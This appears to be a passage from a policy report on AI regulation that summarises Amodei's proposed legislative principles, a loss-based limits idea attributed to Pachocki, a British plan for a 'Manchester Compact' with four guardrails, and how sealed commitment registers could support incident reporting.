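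Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for US legislation in November. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants required risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also wants a slower pace at the frontier, but considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, notes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Of these proposals, the embedded evaluators are closest to a private opening, because they would see confidential data and report on it.

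OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and promise not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees three drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Both companies published their loss curves, and an owner who is willing to publish a figure does not need to hash it.

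Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" between governments on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage the risks; and the public can be confident that AI is a force for good. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government is putting this agreement ahead of a British AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. ai-monitor doubts that voluntary promises can keep up, and criticizes rules that apply only once a product reaches the market.

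Hashed declarations are not part of the letter's request, Amodei's principles or Burnham's guardrails. A commitment scheme could support some of them, most obviously incident reporting, where a sealed daily register would show when a developer first recorded an incident. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami on December 14 and 15. The guardrails on openness and independent checks apply to developers, so a government that runs its own AI systems, as Country A does, would have to accept the same duties.
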